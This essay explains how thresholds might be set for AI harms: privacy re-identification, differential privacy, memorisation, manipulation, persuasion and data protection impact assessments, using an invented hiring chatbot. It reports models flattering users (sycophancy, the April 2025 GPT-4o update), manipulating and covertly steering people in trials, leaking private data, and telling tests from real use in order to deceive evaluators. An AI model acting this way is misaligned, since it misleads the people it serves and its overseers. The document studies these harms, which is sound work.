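The 9% figure rests on precedent. US Medicare, for example, bars researchers from reporting any count between 1 and 10, according to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024). Other bodies use minimum cell sizes of 3, 5 or 20, and the Institute of Medicine appendix states that there is "no agreed-upon threshold". Its examples include a minimum of 3 for HIV data and 5 for abortion data, so some of the most sensitive facts have had some of the weakest protection. The test in Canadian law is whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, which gives no basis for choosing 9% over 5% or 20%.

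A company that accepts 0.09 still has a lot of freedom in calculating the risk. Health Canada lets it count matching people in a wider population than the trial, if that better reflects the real risk. Suppose 40 women in the tool's full applicant pool fit the description, and outsiders can't tell whose transcripts the provider released. The risk for the group of 8 becomes 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025, so the original release meets the threshold with no change to the data. This is fair if outsiders remain unable to tell whose transcripts were released, but applicants talk about their interviews, which could reveal who was included.

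Sharing the data privately gives the provider another way to meet the threshold. For a deliberate attack, the appendix calculates the risk by multiplying the chance that the recipient attempts one by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the provider gives the transcripts to one university under contract and puts the chance of an attempt at 30%, the risk falls from 0.125 to 0.0375, but nobody can measure that 30% with any confidence.

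Transcripts also contain free text. Twelve women may share an age band and a region, but if only one mentions running the bakery opposite the station, a reader could identify her. Unless the provider finds and removes such remarks, the 0.083 figure applies only to the spreadsheet columns, not to the transcripts the provider is about to publish.

Companies at first made little use of the number, perhaps for reasons like these. For 26 of 29 medicines in the European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, companies assessed the risk in words such as "low", and they gave figures for only 2. The 2024 form requires companies to justify an assessment made in words.

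Even a correct calculation does not cover what an outsider can learn about someone without finding her record. If all 12 women in a group told the chatbot that they take medication for anxiety, an outsider who knows that a friend is among them learns this about her. Some techniques require variety within each group, but the agency is reluctant to recommend them because they limit what scientists can infer from the data.

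### Differential privacy and epsilon

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition that doesn't depend on guessing what outsiders know. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets how much "hardly" allows:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

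D and D′ are two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, M is the publishing method, S is any set of possible results, and e is about 2.718. When ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal, so the results reveal nothing about that person's record. The same is true for every other person's record, so the results are useless as statistics.

The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose the provider publishes how many applicants mentioned a disability, and the true count is 40. One person's record can change that count by at most 1. With the standard type of noise and ε = 1, the published figure falls within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. With ε = 0.1, the margin grows to 30 and the figure is of little use.

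Epsilon also limits what an observer can learn. Suppose someone knows every other applicant's record and thinks there is a 1% chance that one woman mentioned a disability, which is odds of 1 to 99. The published count can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so with ε = 1 they rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. This protection weakens quickly as epsilon increases, because epsilon is an exponent.

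### How the US census chose its epsilon

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because computers had become powerful enough to break its older method, which relied mainly on swapping data between households. The table uses the same 1% suspicion for each privacy budget the bureau tried, where each budget is the sum of those for people and for housing.

| Data | Epsilon | Highest level a 1% suspicion could reach |
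|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data, 2019–2020 | 4.5 | 48% |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 12.2 | 99.95% |
| Final redistricting data | 19.61 | 99.99997% |

At 19.61, the odds can grow by a factor of about 330 million, so the formal bound allows an observer to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

The bureau had warned that the final epsilon would be well above the first. U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports a value of 12.2, reached after more than 600 experimental runs. People who used the data then asked for better figures on race, ethnicity, small places and tribal areas. U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) describes how an internal committee agreed and raised epsilon again. So the bureau set targets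 for accuracy and accepted whatever privacy was left after the data met them.

Ron Jarmin, the bureau's acting director, called the result the best balance between usable statistics and the legal duty to protect people's answers. The bureau refused some requests, including one for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks. The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had complained that the data were too inaccurate, later said that such a high epsilon would protect hardly anyone, according to News Center Maine. Alabama sued because it thought the noise would damage the figures too much.

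Ruggles is right about the bound, but it is only an upper limit. It covers an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and combines every published table, and a real attacker will usually learn far less. The census data may therefore protect people quite well, but the bureau cannot show this with an epsilon of 19.61. It would need other evidence, such as simulated attacks.

### Why there is no universal epsilon

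*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats epsilon as one part of a guarantee that also depends on the "unit of privacy", meaning what counts as one record. It doesn't recommend a single epsilon for everyone. If the invented tool protects each interview with ε = 1, an applicant with ten interviews may have a total epsilon of 10, which could raise a 1% suspicion about her to 99.6%. Another provider that advertises ε = 3 for each person, however many interviews she has, protects her much better despite the larger advertised epsilon.

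The harm also depends on context. A rise from 1% to 2.7% may be harmless when the secret is a favourite sport but dangerous when it is an illegal abortion. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) argues that this difficulty is no reason to prefer other methods, because any serious estimate of privacy risk must account for context. The 0.09 threshold supports that argument. It seems easier to interpret than epsilon largely because someone has already assumed which details an outsider knows.

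### Testing language models for memorised personal data

Language models raise the same problem even when nobody publishes a data set. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so if the provider trains the invented chatbot on old interviews, it might reveal one applicant's phone number to another.

A common test for memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Google used this test in its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), counting near matches as well as exact ones, then scanned the memorised passages for personal information and found none. Later that year it released VaultGemma, a small model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of at most 2, and the test detected no memorisation. However, the privacy guarantee applied to single passages of 1,024 tokens, so a phone number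 that appears in hundreds of passages has much weaker protection. Google also judged the model to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Testing each passage once can miss text that a model reproduces only occasionally. *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (Jamie Hayes and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the probability that a passage appears at least once in n attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a phone number each time, a single attempt will almost certainly not reveal it. Over 1,000 attempts, which a chatbot with many users gets in an afternoon, the chance that the number appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

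These works report rates or ways to measure them, but none says what rate is acceptable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, came closest in a December 2024 opinion. It said a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is "insignificant", but it gave no figure for what counts as insignificant.

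The provider could set its own threshold by planting 1,000 fictional applicants, each with a made-up phone number, in the training data. It would then try to extract each number 1,000 times and fail the tool if even one appeared. If none appeared, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar records are extractable with that effort. This result would not cover more sophisticated attacks, or numbers that occur more often in the training data than the planted ones.

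### Identification is not intrusion

All these numbers measure whether someone can connect data to a person or learn that the person's data was included. The invented tool already knows who every applicant is. If it infers from a woman's chat answers that she is pregnant and tells the recruiter, it identifies nobody new, and it could do this after passing every test above. An employer that records its staff's keystrokes all day also identifies nobody new, because it already knows their names.

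Language models can infer personal traits without having memorised data about the person. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models inferred these traits from clues in the comments, so removing every memorised record from their training data would not have prevented the inferences.

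The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains privacy violations differently. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that privacy means information flows appropriately for its setting, so people can share a great deal and still have privacy. Her later work describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a miscarriage in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and most people would call it a violation even though the fact and the person are the same.

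On this account, the provider would test information flows. It could run 1,000 simulated interviews in which an applicant mentions a hospital appointment while arranging a time to talk. The scheduling system is allowed to learn that she is busy on Tuesday. The provider counts a breach if the recruiter's summary mentions the hospital, or if her score is lower than in an otherwise identical interview where the appointment is with a plumber. It can then set a threshold for breaches per 1,000 interviews.

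Yijia Shao and colleagues built tests of this kind in *PrivacyLens* (2024), where a language model acts for a user, for example by writing an email with access to the user's private files. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 in about 39%. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a provider that tests its model only with such questions will underestimate how often it leaks information.

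The count depends on someone deciding which information flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are appropriate, but she also asks whether a flow serves the purposes of the setting, because an accepted norm can be wrong. For example, employers once routinely asked women whether they planned to have children. However, an employer and an applicant may disagree about the purposes of hiring. The provider would also have to rate how serious each breach is.

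## Setting thresholds for manipulation and epistemic harm

A provider can measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds, but that figure does not show whether the chatbot manipulated them, because good arguments change minds too. Suppose the invented hiring tool tells an applicant that a job comes with free childcare, and she accepts the job. The tool has informed her if the childcare exists and tricked her if it doesn't, but a test that records only her decision would score both conversations the same. The provider therefore has to define manipulation before it can choose what to measure.

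### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A tester using this definition would question applicants after the interview and count how many had noticed what the chatbot was trying to make them do.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is obvious. He borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she still cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman's trick was manipulation would depend on whether the customer was alert enough to see through it. Under that definition, a provider could improve its results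 by testing the tool on suspicious people.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a version in which a manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, feel an unwarranted emotion or pay attention to the wrong thing. A tester would check the tool's statements against the facts, which is fairly easy, and judge whether any fear or guilt it provokes fits the situation, which is harder. This account does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which need no trick, so some philosophers count pressure as a second kind of manipulation.

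Klenk thinks manipulators pick a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. He first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a schemer. On this account, a tester would look at how the provider chose the tool's wording. If the provider tried twenty versions of a request and kept whichever one most applicants agreed to, without asking whether it informed them, the provider manipulated them even if every word was true. The account also covers parents who distract small children, and Klenk accepts that such influence is often permissible. Indifference is therefore a good reason to investigate the tool, but it is too common to be a reason to fail it.

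### The legal test in Article 5(1)(a)

The AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if three elements are all present:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision "appreciably", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
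3. **Significant harm.** That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the second element in line with EU consumer law, which has a similar test for unfair selling. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it can be reversed. The provider need not intend the harm. Lawful persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's choices falls outside the ban. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for "appreciably" or "significant".

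Suppose the invented tool falsely tells an applicant that her rivals have accepted lower pay, and she settles for £2,000 a year less than she would have asked for. The first two elements are probably present, and a court might well find the loss significant for someone earning £24,000. If the tool instead talks her into letting the employer reuse her interview to train other software, the technique could be just as manipulative, but the harm to her is probably too small for the ban to apply.

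*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives two reasons for testers to look below this legal line. Small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails. A provider that wants to prevent such harms needs its own thresholds.

### What persuasion trials measure

Researchers usually measure influence by asking people how far they agree with a statement, letting some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then asking everyone again. The effect is the difference in final answers between the people who talked to the chatbot and a control group who didn't.

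*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of this kind, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's views 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them an estimated 15.9 points. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point, although many people had feared this kind of targeting most. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

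*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
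| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models also changed what people did with real money. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the same charity.

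These effects are large, but they would be a poor basis for a manipulation threshold because the models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If the provider capped persuasion, the invented tool might exceed the cap because it answered every question about pensions and shift patterns.

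The trials give a strong reason to check whether those claims are true. In the 2025 trials, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% when told to argue with information. Models apparently became less accurate as they packed in more claims. The falsehoods did not seem to be what made them persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts did not significantly increase its effect. Listeners did not notice the inaccuracy in the 2026 trials, where the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt lied to. A provider that relies on complaints or satisfaction scores would therefore miss most false statements.

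How long an effect lasts also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later trials, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, typically ten months later. Many studies don't measure persistence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment with 1,035 people on manipulative chatbot conversations, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. Fading is less reassuring in hiring than in politics, because an applicant who accepts a low salary based on a false belief still has that salary after the belief fades.

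### Why wording and effect need separate tests

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation itself with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a sum between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics on half of the people it talked to, while for the other half they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

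An AI grader then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions changed more minds on policy than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant.

Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other people or made the participant doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. But they do show that a provider has to both count the tactics in transcripts and measure the effect on people, because it can't infer one from the other. The results also differed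 by subject and country, especially between India and the other two countries, so a provider should test a hiring tool on job applicants in the places where it sells the tool.

A person's choices can shift a long way without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the products were secretly sponsored. When a search engine promoted the sponsored products, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the rate expected by chance, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them. A "Sponsored" label made no significant difference, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, people detected that intent less than 10% of the time. Comparing the chatbot with the search engine reveals this influence, which a threshold based on whether people notice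 it would miss.

### Sycophancy, slant and emotional reliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It is an epistemic harm even when nobody benefits from it, because it confirms people's mistakes. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by questioning a model's answers and asking whether it was sure. One early Claude model wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. People rated the flattering answers as better, so user ratings would reward sycophancy.

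The provider could test the invented tool with pairs of interviews that differ in one remark. In one interview, the applicant says she thinks £40,000 is a realistic salary for the job, and in the other she says it is probably too much. If the tool then gives different information about typical pay in the two interviews, it is changing the facts to suit the applicant's opinion. The provider can use the share of pairs in which this happens as a proxy measure.

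Anthropic used a similar method for political slant in 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as for essays defending a Republican policy and the Democratic alternative, and checked whether they helped equally well with both. An AI grader judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for writing essays but works less well for factual questions, where one side may have better evidence. A hiring tool will rarely discuss elections, but an applicant might ask whether to join a union, and a tool sold to employers could easily give a slanted answer.

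Emotional reliance is harder to judge, because someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be getting comfort or losing friends. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate is based on signs in conversations, so it doesn't show how many of these people were worse off. The provider of a companion app would need a threshold for reliance, but the provider of a tool that interviews each applicant once can reasonably leave it out, as long as it records why.

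### The thresholds developers have set

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that would require extra safeguards. A model reaches the critical level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how the company measures influence, but not how much influence would count as substantial.

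OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in 2023, had four levels of persuasion. A model at the "high" level could be as persuasive as a nationwide agent of change, such as the winner of a political campaign, and OpenAI would not release a model that remained at that level after safeguards. When the company removed persuasion in April 2025, it said it would deal with the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues later included GPT-5.4 in their trials, in which AI was on average more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to say whether such a result counted as "high".

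The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly restores that duty. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess harmful manipulation, set measurable tiers for the risk, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI signed, so it has to define tiers for a risk it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. Each company decides where to set those tiers, much as the provider of a hiring tool does under the draft European standard.

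*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many companies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

Outside researchers have not found these thresholds much easier to set. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for eight categories of risk. One of their thresholds for persuasion is misinformation "causing immediate severe harms" that faster spread could make worse. They give an example of a more exact version, which uses an increase in reach of "x%", but they leave x blank. For discrimination, they would fail a model whose bias exceeds "acceptable industry standards" and produces a substantial disparity.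 They suggest in a footnote that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, but only if the evaluator also checks combinations of groups.

Raman and colleagues give a numerical threshold for models that deceive their evaluators. They would treat the risk as intolerable if a model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that the model is safe. A model that guesses is right half the time, which gives the threshold a natural baseline. Misinformation has no such baseline, and its severity depends on the subject. Raman and colleagues note that bad advice about house plants matters less than equally frequent bad advice about health, and they recommend separate thresholds for each use. A provider with one product and one kind of user can therefore set more exact thresholds than they could.

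### Blocking a release without a number

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 shows what can happen when a harm has no threshold. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update anyway.

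OpenAI then promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. This is sensible, because a harm can be unacceptable even if nobody can measure it well. But a company that decides case by case which signals are bad enough can still rationalize a release. It could instead set a rule beforehand, for example that if two of five testers independently report flattery, it will delay the release until someone has investigated.

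### Two thresholds for the invented tool

For the invented hiring tool, the provider could set one threshold for what the tool says and another for what it gets people to do:

- At most 1% of interviews may contain a false statement that could change an applicant's decision.
- The chat's wording may raise the share of applicants who consent to reuse of their data by at most 5 percentage points over a neutral notice.

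#### False statements

The first threshold draws on the trickery account. To apply it, the provider must first list the subjects that could change an applicant's decision. These might be pay, hours, contract terms, deadlines, competing applicants, legal rights, uses of data and reasons for rejection. Checkers then compare each statement on these subjects with the employer's records. Errors on other subjects, such as the office decor, don't count. Nobody has to prove that a false statement changed a particular applicant's mind, which would usually be impossible.

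Measuring the share of interviews that contain a falsehood, rather than the share of statements that are false, stops the provider from lowering its error rate by having the tool say more. Suppose the tool makes 20 relevant statements in each interview, and each independently has a 0.5% chance (one in 200) of being false. Then 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5% of interviews would contain at least one falsehood. To meet the threshold, no more than about one statement in 2,000 could be false. Political chatbots have far higher error rates, but they argue about any topic and are instructed to persuade. A hiring tool can take its answers about pay and hours from the employer's records and decline to answer when the records don't cover the question.

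As with pregnancies, no finite test could show that the tool met a threshold of zero. The argument for 1% over a looser figure such as 5% is that an applicant may have several interviews with the tool. Over ten interviews, an applicant would have a 9.6% chance of hearing at least one such falsehood at the 1% rate, and a 40% chance at the 5% rate. Even 1% means 1,000 misled applicants in every 100,000 interviews, so the provider should correct the errors it finds and tell the people affected.

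The allowance is for mistakes, but without a further rule, a sales team could use it for the most profitable lie, such as the one about rivals' pay. The provider should therefore ban any false statement that it or the employer scripted or told the tool to make, even if the tool rarely makes it.

As with the disparity threshold, the provider should have to show that the tool passes. If checkers find no relevant falsehood in 299 randomly chosen interviews, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If they check 1,000 interviews, they could find relevant falsehoods in up to four and the provider could still be that confident.

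#### Consent to data reuse

The second threshold covers influence that involves no false statement, such as guilt, nagging or a request timed for when the applicant most wants to please. This fits a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports is widely held among medical ethicists, that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The provider would randomly show some applicants a plain written notice and let the chatbot ask the others. If 40% consent after reading the notice, the chatbot passes as long as no more than 45% of the applicants it asks consent.

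Some increase in consent may be legitimate. A chatbot can explain that reuse means the employer will consider the applicant for other vacancies, and a few people will agree once they understand this. A threshold of zero would rule out that explanation, while a much looser one would allow the kind of steering that Salvi and colleagues observed, where the chatbot raised the choice of sponsored products by 39 points. A threshold of five points leaves some room for clearer explanation, but there is no research basis for choosing five over four or six. It would allow 50 in every 1,000 applicants to consent because of the wording.

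The notice matters as much as the numerical threshold, because a provider could raise the baseline with a pre-ticked box and so make a pushy chatbot look harmless. The gift-card experiment by Acquisti and colleagues showed that a starting point can strongly affect privacy choices. The notice should contain the same facts as the chat, give "yes" and "no" equal prominence and preselect neither. Someone outside the sales team should approve it before the trial. Even then, the notice will be only approximately neutral, because one fact has to come first.

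An average can also hide heavy pressure on a few people. If the chat raised consent by 40 points among the tenth of applicants who most need a job and had no effect on anyone else, the overall increase would be 4 points and the tool would pass. The provider should therefore apply the same 5-point threshold to groups such as unemployed applicants, where it has enough data. The provider needs roughly 1,200 people in each arm of the trial for a good chance of showing that the increase is below 5 points, assuming that about 40% of people consent and the chat has no effect.

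Meeting the threshold would not make the consent legally valid. The European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that current or future employees can consent freely to an employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. The threshold limits how much pressure the chatbot adds to that fear.

#### What slips through

A tool could meet both thresholds and still mislead people with true statements, for example by describing a company's generous holidays but not its unpaid overtime. The provider could count leaving out certain facts, such as overtime and notice periods, as a false statement, but it would have to choose those facts in advance.

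Slow epistemic harm is harder to detect. The first threshold covers made-up reasons for rejection, since an applicant might retrain or stop applying because of them. But if thirty employers use thirty different tools, each tool can stay below 1% while applicants as a group gradually lose any reliable idea of what employers want. No single provider has the data to detect this. A regulator or research group would have to follow applicants for years and compare what they believe about hiring with how employers actually choose.

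## How data protection impact assessments rate harm

An organisation that cannot count a harm can still rate it, for example as "limited" or "severe". Data protection law has required such ratings since 2018. Organisations in the EU or UK must complete a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. As Rijo explains in *DPIA* (2026), organisations used to notify the regulator in advance, whereas the GDPR makes them assess their own risks. They must consult the regulator only if they conclude that a high risk remains.

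A DPIA covers more than privacy. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced, included discrimination and interference with freedom of thought among the risks to assess in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). A DPIA for the invented hiring tool could therefore rate discrimination, and perhaps manipulation, as long as the harm comes from using applicants' data. Slow epistemic harm fits less well, although the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts in *Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs)* (2018) that a loss of public trust may count as a risk.

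### Who needs a DPIA

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out the DPIA. For the invented tool, this is usually the employer. The provider must help, and the Article 29 Working Party allows the maker of a product to prepare its own DPIA, but each employer still has to assess its own use. The provider therefore judges the tool's residual risk under the AI Act, and the employer judges it again under the GDPR.

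The GDPR names three activities that always require a DPIA: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For everything else, the Working Party lists nine criteria:

1. evaluating or scoring people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
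4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. processing on a large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, including employees
8. innovative technology
9. processing that keeps people from using a right, a service or a contract

Processing that meets two criteria usually needs a DPIA, whatever safeguards the controller plans, and processing that meets only one sometimes does too. But the Working Party gives an individual doctor's processing of patient records as an example that needs no DPIA, even though it meets two criteria.

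The invented tool clearly needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because it scores people, uses new technology, affects who gets an employment contract, and is used on applicants who can hardly refuse. Global Security Mag's *What is behind CNIL release on PIA eligible data processing activities?* reports that the French list of processing that requires a DPIA includes profiling for managing staff. The ICO also requires a DPIA whenever AI is combined with any of the nine criteria.

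### From description to residual risk

The employer first describes what data the tool uses, for what purpose, who sees it and how long it is kept. It then considers necessity and proportionality, much as a court would under the proportionality test, and asks whether a less intrusive method would work. It rates the risks only after completing both steps.

This order matters because some processing should be ruled out before anyone rates its risks. CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015), from the French data protection regulator, separates the legal principles, which it calls "non-negotiable", from the risks that an organisation may manage. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. If an employer bought the invented tool to detect illness and no exception applied, the plan would be unlawful however low its risk rating. The rating is for harms that may follow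 from otherwise lawful processing, for example if a ranking model has learned to mark down people who have been ill.

For each risk, the employer rates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It then chooses safeguards and rates the remaining risk. The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* lets the employer consider the costs and benefits of each safeguard, as ALARP does for factory owners. If the employer has a data protection officer, it must record the officer's advice and should explain any decision to go against it.

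### When a high risk remains

If the residual risk is high, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing. This is the only cutoff in the procedure, and exceeding it does not necessarily rule out the processing. According to the ICO, a controller may decide that even a high risk is acceptable, given the benefits of the processing and the difficulty of reducing the risk.

The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases. The Article 29 Working Party notes that the regulator has to give advice only if it thinks the processing would break the GDPR. The regulator therefore rules on whether the plan is legal, which isn't quite the same as whether the risk is acceptable. It can also use its ordinary powers to issue a warning, order changes or ban the processing. A controller that skips a required consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million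 or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

There seems to be no EU-wide count of how often controllers consult the regulator. Even a good count would not show how often they should have, because an employer that rates its residual risk as medium never has to consult, and the law does not require it to publish the DPIA. The employer also has a reason to choose "medium", since consulting could delay the tool by up to 14 weeks.

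### Three ways to rate severity

CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) defines four levels of severity by how hard it would be for a person to recover, and gives examples of each, including some that concern work.

| Level | What happens to the person | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | A few inconveniences, which they overcome without any problem | Feeling that someone has invaded their privacy, without objective harm |
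| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences, which they overcome despite a few difficulties | Missed promotion, inaccurate profiling, advertising based on a pregnancy they wanted to keep private |
| 3. Significant | Significant consequences, which they overcome with real and serious difficulties | Refusal of a job, loss of a job, feeling of discrimination |
| 4. Maximum | Significant or irreversible consequences, which they may not overcome | Inability to work, long-term psychological illness, death |

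Recovery is a sensible basis for comparing harms that have no common unit, because each can be judged by whether the person recovers. But it is a poor guide to wrongs that leave no lasting damage. CNIL lists discrimination as a feeling, so, as with the Vento bands, it is unclear how to rate discrimination against an applicant who never finds out about it.

Regulators also disagree about where particular harms belong. CNIL puts the loss of a job at level 3, for consequences that people should be able to overcome. The Article 29 Working Party gives a layoff as an example of a consequence that people may not overcome, and CNIL uses almost the same words to define level 4. CNIL warns, however, that its examples may not suit every context.

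CNIL's likelihood scale also has four levels, which CNIL illustrates with the theft of paper documents. The likelihood of theft is negligible if the papers are in a room with a badge reader and an access code, and maximum if they are in a public lobby. The scale suits threats such as burglary and hacking, but it is harder to apply to a hiring tool that harms people while working as its designers intended.

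The ICO suggests a grid with three levels on each side:

| | Remote | Reasonable possibility | More likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Low risk | High risk | High risk |
| **Some impact** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **Minimal impact** | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

Organisations adapt the labels. A form used by Warwickshire County Council, for example, has "remote, possible or probable" for likelihood and "minimal, significant or severe" for harm.

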